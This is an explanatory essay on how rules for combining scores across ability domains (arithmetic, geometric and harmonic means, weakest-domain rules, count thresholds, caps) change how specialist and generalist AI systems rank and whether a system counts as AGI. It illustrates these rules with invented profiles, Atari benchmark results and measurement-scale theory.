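# Breadth or Peak Performance: How the Rule for Combining Abilities Decides Which AI Ranks Higher and Whether AGI Has Arrived

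## What it means to rank a specialist against a generalist

AlphaFold is an artificial intelligence (AI) system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and compares it with the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. It then predicts the position of each atom and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. No biologist can do this by reading the sequence, and measuring a structure in the laboratory can take months or years. Later versions also accept DNA, RNA and small molecules as input, but the task is still to predict structures. AlphaFold cannot write an email, add up a bill or answer a question about its own output.

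A general assistant such as ChatGPT takes in text, and usually images and files, and produces text, computer code or actions on a computer. It runs on a language model, a program first trained to predict the next word of a passage. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, as saying that such models differ from chess engines and other specialists because there is no fixed list of things one can ask them to do. To keep the contrast with AlphaFold simple, suppose an assistant drafts letters, explains tax rules, translates text and repairs code, all passably but not brilliantly. The best assistants of 2026 are well past that. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes current models as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough.

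Whether a specialist or a generalist AI ranks as more capable depends on how one combines abilities that have little in common. The same choice decides whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks.

### Profiles, domains and the reference human

Any comparison starts with each system's capability profile, which lists its score in each domain. A domain is an area of ability that testers score separately, such as mathematics or long-term memory. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the point of a profile with the example of a high jumper. Someone who knows that the athlete clears two metres can predict what will happen at a bar of three, but knowing only that she cleared 85% of her attempts isn't enough, because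 the percentage leaves out how high the bars were.

Researchers use different lists of domains. Prunty and colleagues use 18 capabilities in four families: memory, executive control, the understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative skill. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses ten domains: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

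Most frameworks also score a system against a reference human, the person or group whose performance sets the human level. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education on the same tasks and under the same conditions as the system. The system's score in a domain is then the percentage of that sample it outperforms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares several definitions, including one that uses a "typical human" and another that uses a "well-educated adult". Genewein and colleagues use the median person for AGI. For superintelligence, they have in mind groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The same system can therefore be above one of these reference levels and below another.

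How good a specialist looks depends heavily on the standard of comparison. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen is superb at chess compared with other people but poor compared with chess programs.

A profile is jagged when it has both very high and very low scores. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He also cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The low points fall in surprising places. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes systems that do well on tasks very hard for individual humans but stumble on seemingly innocuous ones. Prunty and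 colleagues give examples of a strength and a weakness: a language model holds far more facts than any person, yet AI systems remain unreliable at perceiving and acting in cluttered, real-world scenes.

People also have uneven abilities, but an employer can assume that an adult has a common foundation of perception, reasoning and communication. Prunty and colleagues argue that nobody can assume this of a machine. AlphaFold is the extreme case because it excels at one task and can do almost nothing else.

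### Why the pair needs a rule

One system dominates another if it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. If a new version of an assistant beats the old one at arithmetic and matches it everywhere else, no rule that rewards better scores will rank the old version higher. Neither AlphaFold nor the assistant dominates the other, because AlphaFold is far better at predicting protein structures and the assistant is better at nearly everything else.

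Even that verdict depends on earlier decisions about which domains to list and how much each should count. The ten faculties listed by Burnell and colleagues do not include predicting protein structure, which would count at most as a small part of problem solving. AlphaFold would therefore score close to zero on all ten, and the assistant would nearly dominate it. Goldfeder and colleagues object that such lists leave out useful things that people cannot do. That is a fair objection to the list, and Burnell and colleagues themselves expect artificial systems to have some cognitive processes that humans lack. But adding protein structure to the list would not settle how much it should count.

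The other decision is where one system ends and the next begins. Musser notes that today's language models can call on other programs for tasks they do poorly, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools. Tested this way, an assistant that can run AlphaFold matches it on proteins, beats it elsewhere, and so dominates it. Burnell and colleagues concede that this is awkward, like calling a person more intelligent because she has a calculator. It won't matter to a buyer, but a researcher who wants to know what the language model can do by itself has to evaluate the two systems separately.

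With the domains fixed and the systems separate, an aggregation rule turns each profile into one number or one yes-or-no verdict. Five rules matter most:

- The average adds up the domain scores and divides by the number of domains, so that strength in one can make up for weakness in another.
- The weakest-domain rule gives the whole system its lowest domain score.
- The best-domain rule gives it its highest.
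- The all-domains threshold passes a system only if it reaches a set mark in every domain.
- The count threshold passes it if it reaches the mark in at least a stated number of domains, such as eight of ten.

AlphaFold ranks higher under the best-domain rule. It ranks lower under the weakest-domain rule, unless the assistant also scores zero in some domain, in which case they tie. The assistant usually ranks higher on the average, because one peak adds little across many domains, though the order may reverse if the scale allows scores far above the human level. On a long list of domains, AlphaFold cannot pass either the count threshold or the all-domains threshold. The assistant might pass the first but fail the second because of a single bad score.

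All of these rules appear in the literature, though often without the names. The philosopher Nick Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligence, which judges a system by its best domain. *AI as IA* (2025) gives as examples the chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi. Genewein and colleagues do not count AlphaFold as a superintelligence because it is superhuman in only one domain, and Google DeepMind's earlier *Levels of AGI* table classifies it as superhuman but narrow. For AGI, Genewein and colleagues require median human performance on "most" cognitive tasks, which is a count threshold without a specified number. But they base their discussion on the Legg-Hutter score, an average over all computable tasks that gives simpler tasks more weight. The two rules can disagree, because a few very high scores can raise an average while performance on most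 tasks stays below the median. Burnell and colleagues describe an all-domains pattern, in which a system beats the sample median in all ten faculties, and expect such a system to do well in many real-world contexts.

An average can also mean more than one thing. Gans pictures a bridge of alternating two-metre and eight-metre spans, where a long span is a stretch of tasks far from anything the model has learned. If each span counts equally, the average is five metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so weighting each span by its length gives an average of 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8).

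Goldfeder and colleagues make the strongest case for the specialist, with AlphaFold as their main example. They argue that a system that devotes all its capacity to one task should beat one that divides it among many, and that training on several tasks at once can make them interfere with one another. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning method is best for every problem. They doubt that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a protein specialist at proteins unless it contained something like that specialist. The theorem is weaker support than their other arguments because it concerns all possible problems, while the problems people care about share a good deal of structure. The whole argument is advice about what to build, so someone could accept it, build the specialists, and still rank a general assistant higher for its breadth.

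### Breadth in the meaning of AGI

The term AGI implied breadth from its first known use. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote of "advanced artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper about future arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can take a human's place in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples include organizing a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, and planning a battle. He feared a war economy that no longer needed people, so a machine that could do only one of these tasks would not have worried him in the same way.

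The term did not catch on until others coined it again. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI "with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond" and had no good title, only a working one, "Real AI". In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he said he dropped it because narrow AI is real AI too. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the book to 2005, but Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, cite it as 2007 and date the coinage to 2001. They quote the book's definition of AGI as systems that can handle many kinds of hard problems in many settings and can learn to deal with problems nobody foresaw when they were built.

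In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes the term "artificial general intelligence" as a reaction to specialist projects like Deep Blue, which had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone with more limited aims, and she points out that some of those narrow projects later helped the whole field.

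The early definitions left open how much breadth is enough. Goertzel wrote that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, and he separated how general a system is from how intelligent it is. Musser illustrates the same distinction with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even humans are not general, since evolution fitted people to a small range of tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that brains can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Both sides can be right about brains, since Hassabis is describing an idealized learner and Goldfeder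 and colleagues an actual one, but neither position settles how many domains an AI must cover.

### Ranking two systems and passing a bar

Arguments about AGI often confuse the question of which of two systems ranks higher with the question of whether one system passes a bar. Ordinary grammar distinguishes the two, since a woman can be healthier than her brother while neither of them is healthy. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) studies words whose application depends on several underlying dimensions, and it treats the plain form and the comparative as separate things to explain. It uses an aggregation function, which takes the order of the objects on each dimension and returns one overall ranking. Combining dimensions is an old difficulty outside AI, and *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* finds it in welfare, democracy and biodiversity.

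A ranking doesn't need a human level as a reference point. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) decides which of two systems is more intelligent by an election in which the voters are environments, meaning tasks that give rewards. Each environment votes for the system that earns more reward in it. A system wins if its voters form a majority, under a chosen definition of which sets of environments count as majorities. AlphaFold would win the votes of protein-related environments and few others, and the size of its lead there would make no difference. The result ranks the two systems but doesn't show whether either is intelligent enough for some purpose.

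A bar requires more decisions than a ranking, because someone has to choose the reference human, the mark, and the number of domains in which a system must reach it. Scientific American noted that the *Levels of AGI* paper doesn't specify the number of tasks at which a narrow system becomes a general one. A bar also gives less information, since it doesn't rank two systems that both fail it. Adding a cut-off turns any ranking score into a bar, but the ranking doesn't determine where the cut-off should go. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by treating intelligence as a continuum, on which they need only a large gap between AGI and superintelligence. That is enough for studying the route from one to the other, but not for determining whether AGI is already here.

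OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Goertzel and Huang could agree on every score in Astra's profile and on its rank above every earlier model, and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

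## How averages, minimums and thresholds order the same systems

Three invented systems show how much the rankings can differ between rules. Each has a score in ten equally weighted domains, with the reference human at 100 in every domain. The specialist scores 400 in one domain and 1 in the other nine. The even generalist scores 40 everywhere. The uneven frontier model scores 200 in six domains, 100 in two, 50 in one and 10 in the last. None of the three dominates another, since the specialist has the highest peak, the generalist has the highest minimum, and the uneven model beats the generalist in all but one domain.

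The specialist resembles AlphaFold but has higher scores outside its specialty, since AlphaFold would score zero on almost every ability on such a list. The assistants of 2026 are closer to the uneven model than to the generalist. All three profiles assume a scale on which "four times as good as a person" is meaningful, which is true of points in a video game but may not be true of social cognition.

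### The power mean

The familiar averages belong to one family, the power means. Let s₁ to sₙ be a system's scores and w₁ to wₙ the weights of the domains, all positive and adding up to 1. The power mean with exponent p is

M_p = (w₁s₁^p + w₂s₂^p + … + wₙsₙ^p)^(1/p)

The formula raises each score to the power p, takes the weighted average of the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and takes the reciprocal of the result. For the uneven model that gives 10 / (6/200 + 2/100 + 1/50 + 1/10) = 10 / 0.17, or 58.8. The formula is undefined at p = 0, because it uses 1/p. But as p approaches 0 from either side, the result approaches the geometric mean, s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ, so mathematicians use that as the value at 0.

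The power mean approaches a system's highest score as p becomes large and positive, and its lowest score as p becomes large and negative. The specialist's mean is 318 at p = 10 and rises towards 400 as p grows, while the uneven model's mean is 12.6 at p = −10 and falls towards 10 as p decreases. The best-domain and weakest-domain rules are therefore the two limits of the same family, and at those limits the weights don't matter as long as none of them is zero.

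A power mean rises with p unless all the scores are equal. The even generalist scores 40 on everything, so its mean is 40 at every exponent, which makes it a convenient baseline for the other two systems.

The exponent works by setting what an extra point is worth. A small gain in one domain raises the total by that domain's weight times (s/M_p)^(p−1) per point, where s is the current score there. For the uneven model, a point in the weakest domain is worth exactly as much as a point in one of the strongest when p = 1. It is worth 20 times as much when p = 0, and 400 times as much when p = −1. (Economists use the same formula for production, with p describing how easily one task's output can replace another's.)

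If the uneven model's developers double its lowest score, from 10 to 20, the arithmetic mean rises only from 146 to 147, while the harmonic mean rises from 58.8 to 83.3. If they double one of the scores of 200 instead, the arithmetic mean rises to 166 and the harmonic mean only to 59.7. The geometric mean rises to about 120 either way, because the same percentage gain in any score has the same effect on it. A laboratory therefore has a reason to improve its model's strongest abilities if it reports the arithmetic mean, and its weakest if it reports the harmonic mean.

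Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls p the compensability exponent and argues for keeping it between −1 and 1. The minimum changes only when the weakest domain improves, so it does not reflect most of a developer's progress. The arithmetic mean can stay high even when a system has almost no ability in a key domain. Fourati therefore averages the power means over the whole range from −1 to 1.

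A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, whatever the other scores are, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of a point, describing this as a minimum detectable competence. A system with nine scores of 100 and one zero then gets a geometric mean of 15.8. Replacing the zero with a full point instead would give 63.1. Few tests could tell a millionth of a point from a whole one on a 100-point scale, so this difference comes from the evaluator's choice of replacement.

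### The three profiles under each rule

The table gives each system's result with and without a cap. A capped score stops at 100, however far the system exceeds the reference human. The generalist never reaches 100, so the cap doesn't change its result.

| Rule | Specialist | Specialist, capped | Even generalist | Uneven model | Uneven model, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best domain (p → ∞) | 400 | 100 | 40 | 200 | 100 |
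| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 40.9 | 10.9 | 40 | 146 | 86 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 40 | 112.3 | 74.1 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 40 | 58.8 | 50 |
| Weakest domain (p → −∞) | 1 | 1 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Domains at 100 or above | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Without a cap, changing the exponent p alone produces four of the six possible orders of the three systems. Above p ≈ 2.7, the specialist ranks first, the uneven model second and the generalist third. Between 2.7 and 0.99, the uneven model leads and the specialist is second. Below 0.99, the generalist overtakes the specialist, and below about −1.5 it overtakes the uneven model too.

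The specialist leads the generalist on the arithmetic mean by only 40.9 to 40, which is why the lead vanishes so close to p = 1. Even if the specialist scored 800 in its one domain, it would stay ahead only down to about p = 0.75. To draw level on the geometric mean, it would need a score of 40^10 in that domain, roughly ten million billion. No score would be high enough on the harmonic mean, because the nine scores of 1 keep the result below 1.12 even if the tenth is infinite. Anyone who ranks a pure specialist above a mediocre generalist is therefore relying on the arithmetic mean, on another mean with p close to or above 1, or on weights that favour the specialist's domain.

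The other reversal matters more for current AI because it compares the uneven model, which is excellent at most things and terrible at one, with the generalist, which is mediocre at everything. The uneven model scores higher at every exponent in Fourati's range. Averaging over that range, with capped scores, gives about 3 for the specialist, 40 for the generalist and 72 for the uneven model. But a range that extended down to −2 would include exponents at which the generalist scores higher. Fourati sets the limits for a practical reason, which is that more negative exponents push uneven profiles towards zero and make the score insensitive. That is a good reason if the aim is a usable number, but it isn't evidence that abilities combine this way.

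### What a cap does

Capping the scores reverses the order of the specialist and the generalist on the arithmetic mean. The specialist wins by 0.9 of a point without the cap and loses by 29.1 points with it. The cap also raises the weight that the specialist's domain needs for the specialist to win. With uncapped scores, 9.8% of the total weight is enough, slightly less than the 10% each domain gets when ten are weighted equally. With capped scores, the domain needs more than 39%.

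DeepMind's researchers ran into this problem on real scores. In 2012 other researchers had proposed a set of 57 Atari video games as a test of general ability, and the field usually summed up a program's results as a mean or median over the games. The score for each game places the program between random play and a human player:

human-normalised score = (program − random) / (human − random)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and the human gets 100%, with no upper limit. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with averaging these scores using two hypothetical programs on twenty tasks. Program A gets 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on the remaining eight, for a mean of 240% and a median of 200%. Program B gets 150% on all twenty. A has the higher mean and median, even though B beats the human on every task and A does no better than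 random play on eight. Capping each score at 100% puts B ahead, with a mean of 100% to A's 60%.

The real programs behaved in much the same way. All learned by trial and error from the game's rewards. The table shows four of them, from 2019 and 2020. The 5th percentile is a less strict version of the minimum, because it uses a score near the bottom of a program's results instead of the score from its worst game.

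| Program | Mean | Capped mean | Games above human | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 5,662% | 89.9% | 51 | 0.03% |
| Agent57 | 4,766% | 100% | 57 | 116.7% |
| R2D2 | 4,622% | 94.3% | 52 | 50.3% |
| Never Give Up | 3,422% | 95.1% | 51 | 64.1% |

MuZero has the highest mean and the lowest capped mean. It scored more than 27,000% on *Beam Rider* but did no better than random play on *Venture*. Raising its scores to human level on all six games it failed would have added only about ten points to its mean of 5,662%, so researchers who wanted a better mean had little reason to work on those games. Puigdomènech and colleagues report that programs published in 2019 still struggled with the same games as programs from 2012, although the averages had risen throughout.

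Capping and counting also rank two programs in the table differently. R2D2 beats the human in one more game than Never Give Up does, but Never Give Up has the higher capped mean. The count depends only on whether a program reached the human score in each game, while the capped mean also depends on how close it came when it fell short.

A cap at human level makes sense when the question is whether a system matches people, because beating them fifty times over in one game doesn't help answer it. A cap also limits how much easy tasks, where enormous scores are easy to get, can distort the result. But it hides the superhuman performance that makes a specialist useful. Under a cap, a program that predicts protein structures better than any laboratory gets the same score as one that only equals a competent person, and even the best-domain rule can no longer separate the specialist from the uneven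 model. I think a cap is suitable for judging human-level breadth but is a poor basis for ranking systems by what they can achieve.

### A bar of 100

If the bar is the reference human's level, whether the uneven model passes depends on the rule. It passes on the uncapped arithmetic and geometric means (146 and 112.3) but fails on the harmonic mean (58.8). Among power means, the result changes at an exponent of about p = −0.24. The model also passes a threshold rule that requires eight of the ten domains, but not one that requires nine or all ten, because it scores only 50 and 10 in the other two.

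Much of this disagreement disappears when scores are capped at 100 and the bar is also 100. The uneven model then fails on every average, with 86, 74.1 and 50. Under the cap, a weighted average can equal 100 only if every score does, because there are no scores above 100 to offset a shortfall in another domain.

With positive weights, every capped power mean with a finite exponent p acts as an all-domains threshold at 100, because it reaches 100 only if every domain scores 100. For positive p, each s^p is at most 100^p, so their weighted average reaches 100^p only if every term does. For negative p, a lower score gives a larger s^p, so a single score below 100 pushes the average above 100^p and the power mean below 100. At p = 0, the same argument works with logarithms. The weakest-domain rule also requires 100 in every domain because it takes the minimum score, whereas the best-domain rule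 requires only one score of 100.

Agent57, for example, reached a capped mean of 100% only when it had beaten the human baseline at all 57 games, so a strict rule and a lenient one would have given the same verdict at that point.

When scores are capped, the combining rules agree on a system that meets the bar on every ability, but they can differ widely on one that doesn't. The uneven model is 86% of the way to the bar on the arithmetic mean, 50% on the harmonic mean and 10% on the minimum. Similarly, Fourati's reference AGI scores 100 at every exponent p, while the published totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall as p drops. Such percentages mostly reflect the choice of exponent, so they are a poor forecast of how soon AGI will arrive.

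The equivalence holds only when the passing score equals the maximum score. If a tester lowers the passing score to 95, as they might to allow for measurement error, the rules give different results again. If a system scores 100 in nine domains, it can pass with a score in the tenth as low as 50 under the arithmetic mean, about 60 under the geometric mean and about 66 under the harmonic mean, while the minimum requires 95.

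The same gap appears on the percentile scale that Burnell and colleagues propose. The scale has a ceiling of 100 but puts the median adult at 50, so high scores in some domains can still offset low scores in others. A system at the 90th percentile in five of ten domains and the 10th in the other five averages 50, the median adult's score, despite being well below that level in half the domains.

### Counting domains, and the last 20 percent

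A count threshold can also be adjusted, by changing the number of domains it requires. A system passes "eight of ten" exactly when its eighth-highest score reaches the mark. Requiring one domain gives the best-domain rule with a cut-off, and requiring all ten gives the all-domains threshold. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a version between the two, the fourth level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-level scale of generality. That level requires mastery of the majority of human cognitive task domains, which means at least six on a list of ten. They proposed the scale because they objected to sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general".

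Counting is partly compensatory, because a pass in one domain makes up for a failure in another. Points above the mark add nothing, so the specialist's 400 counts the same as a 100. Once a system has its eight passes, the other two scores have no effect. The uneven model could drop from 50 and 10 to zero in those two domains and still pass.

A small change in the pass mark can sharply change how many domains a system passes. The even generalist passes in all ten domains at a mark of 40 but in none at 41, while the uneven model passes in nine at either mark. Requiring a pass in every domain therefore favours the generalist at a mark of 40, whereas requiring eight passes favours the uneven model at a mark of 100. The uneven model's pass under the second rule is fragile because two of its eight passing scores are exactly 100. If one of them fell to 99 on a retest, the model would fail, although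 its uncapped arithmetic mean would drop only from 146 to 145.9.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that a system that exceeds people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20% contains. The uneven model is such a system if "exceeds" includes matching. Most people would say it is nearly finished if its two weak domains were musical pitch and reaction time, but probably not if they were reasoning and long-term memory, even though it would still match or exceed people in eight domains with the same scores.

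The objection also applies to every power mean with equal weights. These means ignore which domain has which score, so moving the 10 from musical pitch to reasoning changes none of the averages in the table. The all-domains threshold is safer because a system that passes it lacks none of the listed abilities. The RAND scenario analysis makes a similar point that if AGI means performing all tasks at the level of human experts, the definition remains coherent no matter how jagged the systems are. But it doesn't measure how far a failing system is from meeting it.

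"Far" can also mean that the missing part will take a lot of work, and the Atari record shows that a count of games passed can be a badly misleading measure of that work. Agent57 passed the human score on 51 of the 57 games within its first 5 billion frames, but took 78 billion to pass the last one, *Skiing*. At 89% of the games, it had used about 6% of the training it would need. Games are much simpler than the domains in an AGI framework, so the ratio should not be applied to those domains, but the order in which Agent57 passed the games was not accidental. Puigdomènech and colleagues trace the four most stubborn games to two difficulties that the easier games had not forced anyone to solve. *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall* require long exploration before any reward appears, and in *Solaris* and *Skiing* the consequences of an action arrive so late that the program struggles to connect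 them to the action.

Developers also can't always add the missing domains without affecting the others. Never Give Up was the first program to score on *Pitfall* without built-in knowledge of the game, but this meant weaker results on easier games. R2D2 could beat the human at *Skiing* if its designers made it give distant rewards more weight, but that setting made its training unstable across the full set. Agent57 solved this problem by learning which setting to use for each game. The number of games a program passes doesn't show whether it needs a small repair or a new method to pass the last two.

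"Far" can also mean that the missing ability cripples the rest. The count reflects this damage only when the tests in one domain also require abilities from the others. If reasoning depends on memory, a system without memory should score badly on reasoning tests that require it, which lowers the count. But a twenty-minute reasoning test doesn't require a memory that lasts for months, so a system can pass it and still be unable to run a six-month project.

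A count threshold can partly answer the objection by making some domains mandatory. For instance, a system might have to pass eight of ten domains, including reasoning and long-term memory. The uneven model would then pass with weak musical pitch and fail with weak reasoning, which is what most people would want. But whoever writes the rule has to justify the list of mandatory domains, and a domain that is essential to an office assistant may be irrelevant to a program that designs drugs.

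## What scores and weights must satisfy before they can be combined

The specialist's score of 400 was supposed to mean four times the ability of the reference human, but few test scores support such a claim. Averaging also assumes that a point in one domain is worth the same whatever the scores in the others, and that the weights have some justification.

### What the numbers mean

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. On an ordinal scale only the order counts, as with finishing places in a race. On an interval scale equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or time, has a true zero, so twice the number means twice the amount.

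Each kind of scale allows certain changes to its numbers. Falmagne and Narens (1983) describe ratio scales as fixed only up to multiplication by a positive constant, so one can convert metres to feet. On an interval scale one can also move the zero, and on an ordinal scale one can substitute any numbers that keep the order. If an allowed change alters the ranking of two AI systems, that ranking depends on the choice of units as well as on the systems.

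Suppose system A scores 10 in mental arithmetic and 40 in a second domain, while system B scores 30 and 15. The arithmetic score is the number of sums a system gets right per minute, as a percentage of the reference human's number. If the tester replaces the reference human, an accountant, with someone a third as fast, both systems' arithmetic scores triple although neither system has changed. The table shows which system ranks higher, with its score first.

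| Change | A | B | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 40 | 30, 15 | A (25 to 22.5) | B (21.2 to 20) | B (15 to 10) |
| First domain tripled | 30, 40 | 90, 15 | B (52.5 to 35) | B (36.7 to 34.6) | A (30 to 15) |
| 50 added to every score | 60, 90 | 80, 65 | A (75 to 72.5) | A (73.5 to 72.1) | B (65 to 60) |

Using the slower human as the reference reverses the order on both the arithmetic mean and the minimum. The minimum uses no weights, but it still depends on the reference human because finding a system's weakest domain requires a common scale for comparing its performance in arithmetic with its performance at something quite different.

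The geometric mean ranks B higher both times, because tripling the scores in one domain multiplies both systems' results by the same factor, √3. According to a theorem in *Determining merged relative scores*, a continuous rule for positive scores keeps the same rankings however the domains are separately rescaled only if it ranks by a product of the scores, each raised to a fixed power, which is essentially the weighted geometric mean. Aczel and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, asked more generally which formulas can merge several numerical judgements, given the type of scale and some basic requirements, such as that merging identical numbers must give that same number. In many cases only the arithmetic mean met the conditions, and in even more cases only the geometric mean did.

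Computer engineers have the same problem when they compare machines by running time. Suppose computer X runs one program in 1 second and another in 10, while Y takes 10 seconds on the first and 1 on the second. If X is the reference machine, Y's relative times are 10 and 0.1. Their arithmetic mean is 5.05, so Y looks about five times slower, but if Y is the reference, X looks slower by the same factor. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for results normalised this way.

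Under the geometric mean, the choice of human doesn't change the ranking, but it does change the combined scores. B's rises from 21.2 to 36.7 when the slower human is the reference, so B passes a threshold of 30 that it failed before. If scores are capped at human level, the ranking can change too, because the choice of human determines which scores are capped. The ranking can also change under Fourati's average over exponents from −1 to 1, because only exponent 0, the geometric mean, keeps it fixed. The geometric mean also requires scores with a true zero. In the table's last row, adding 50 to every score moves the zero, and the system with the higher geometric mean changes from B to A.

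### What kind of scale AI tests provide

A benchmark percentage is a ratio scale for questions answered correctly, since a score of 20% means twice as many correct answers as 10%. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that it is at best an ordinal scale for the ability behind the answers. Someone who gets six of ten questions right on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better.

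More elaborate measures have the same problem. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, which first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later, after Epoch changed the scale, gave the same model 150. Ratios of index scores are therefore meaningless. Differences between scores may be meaningful, but the essay points out that they depend on the S-shaped curve Epoch assumes between ability and benchmark score, and that other curves can fit the data just as well.

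The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has a 50% success rate. The time horizon has a true zero, but ability may not be proportional to it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have added more ability than the whole history of AI before it. The essay rightly treats this as a reason to doubt the proportionality.

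Averages of ratings have a similar weakness. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that leaderboards routinely treat ordinal scores as if the steps between them were equal. This can reverse the estimated effects, and collecting more data doesn't fix the problem. The paper recommends a statistical model that estimates both the spacing of the steps and how harshly each rater scores.

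Even two percentages from the same test may not measure the same thing. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions when a program extracted the answers from its text, and 86.6% when the scoring used the probabilities it assigned to the options. If a leaderboard averages the two kinds of percentage together, its ranking partly reflects differences in scoring method.

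In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to build ratio scales with a common unit. They grade each test question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. With each step up, roughly a tenth as many people can answer. The ability to answer a level 3 question is therefore about equally rare in every domain, which is the sort of comparison the weakest-domain rule needs. It is more doubtful that these are ratio scales, because the designers chose to count level 4 as twice the demand of level 2, although only about a hundredth as many people can solve a level 4 question.

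Pass marks require much less of a scale. If the mark in each domain is a particular person's score, any relabelling that preserves the order of the scores changes the mark too, so the same systems pass. The all-domains and count thresholds therefore work even on ordinal scales, though the choice of person still affects which systems pass.

### When abilities can be added

Even with better scales, adding the scores is justified only if further conditions hold. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set these out in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The basic one is preferential independence, which means that the trade-offs someone makes among some domains don't depend on the levels of the others. If there are at least three domains and this holds for every group of them, then under mild technical conditions one can rescale each domain so that the totals rank the systems correctly.

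Memory and reasoning fail this test for long projects. Suppose a company wants an assistant for six-month projects that involve some translation. If the assistant remembers its work for months, the company might give up 20 points of translation for 10 points of reasoning. If the assistant forgets everything after each conversation, better reasoning adds little, and the company would rather keep the translation points. The company's trade-off between reasoning and translation depends on memory, so no weighted sum will always match its preferences, however the scores are rescaled.

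When a choice involves chance, Keeney and Raiffa require a stronger condition, additive independence. The choice must depend only on the chances of each score in each domain, not on which scores occur together. Suppose an assistant's usefulness is its memory score times its reasoning score, divided by 100. One development plan has an even chance of producing 90 in both domains or 10 in both. Another has an even chance of producing 90 in memory and 10 in reasoning, or the reverse. Each domain's scores have the same chances under both plans, so the expected arithmetic mean is 50 under both. But the expected usefulness is 41 under the first plan and 9 under the second.

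The product works for ranking finished systems on these two domains alone, because its logarithm is a sum. The geometric mean gives the same order. The weaker condition is enough for such a ranking, but a forecast or a gamble also depends on the size of the differences.

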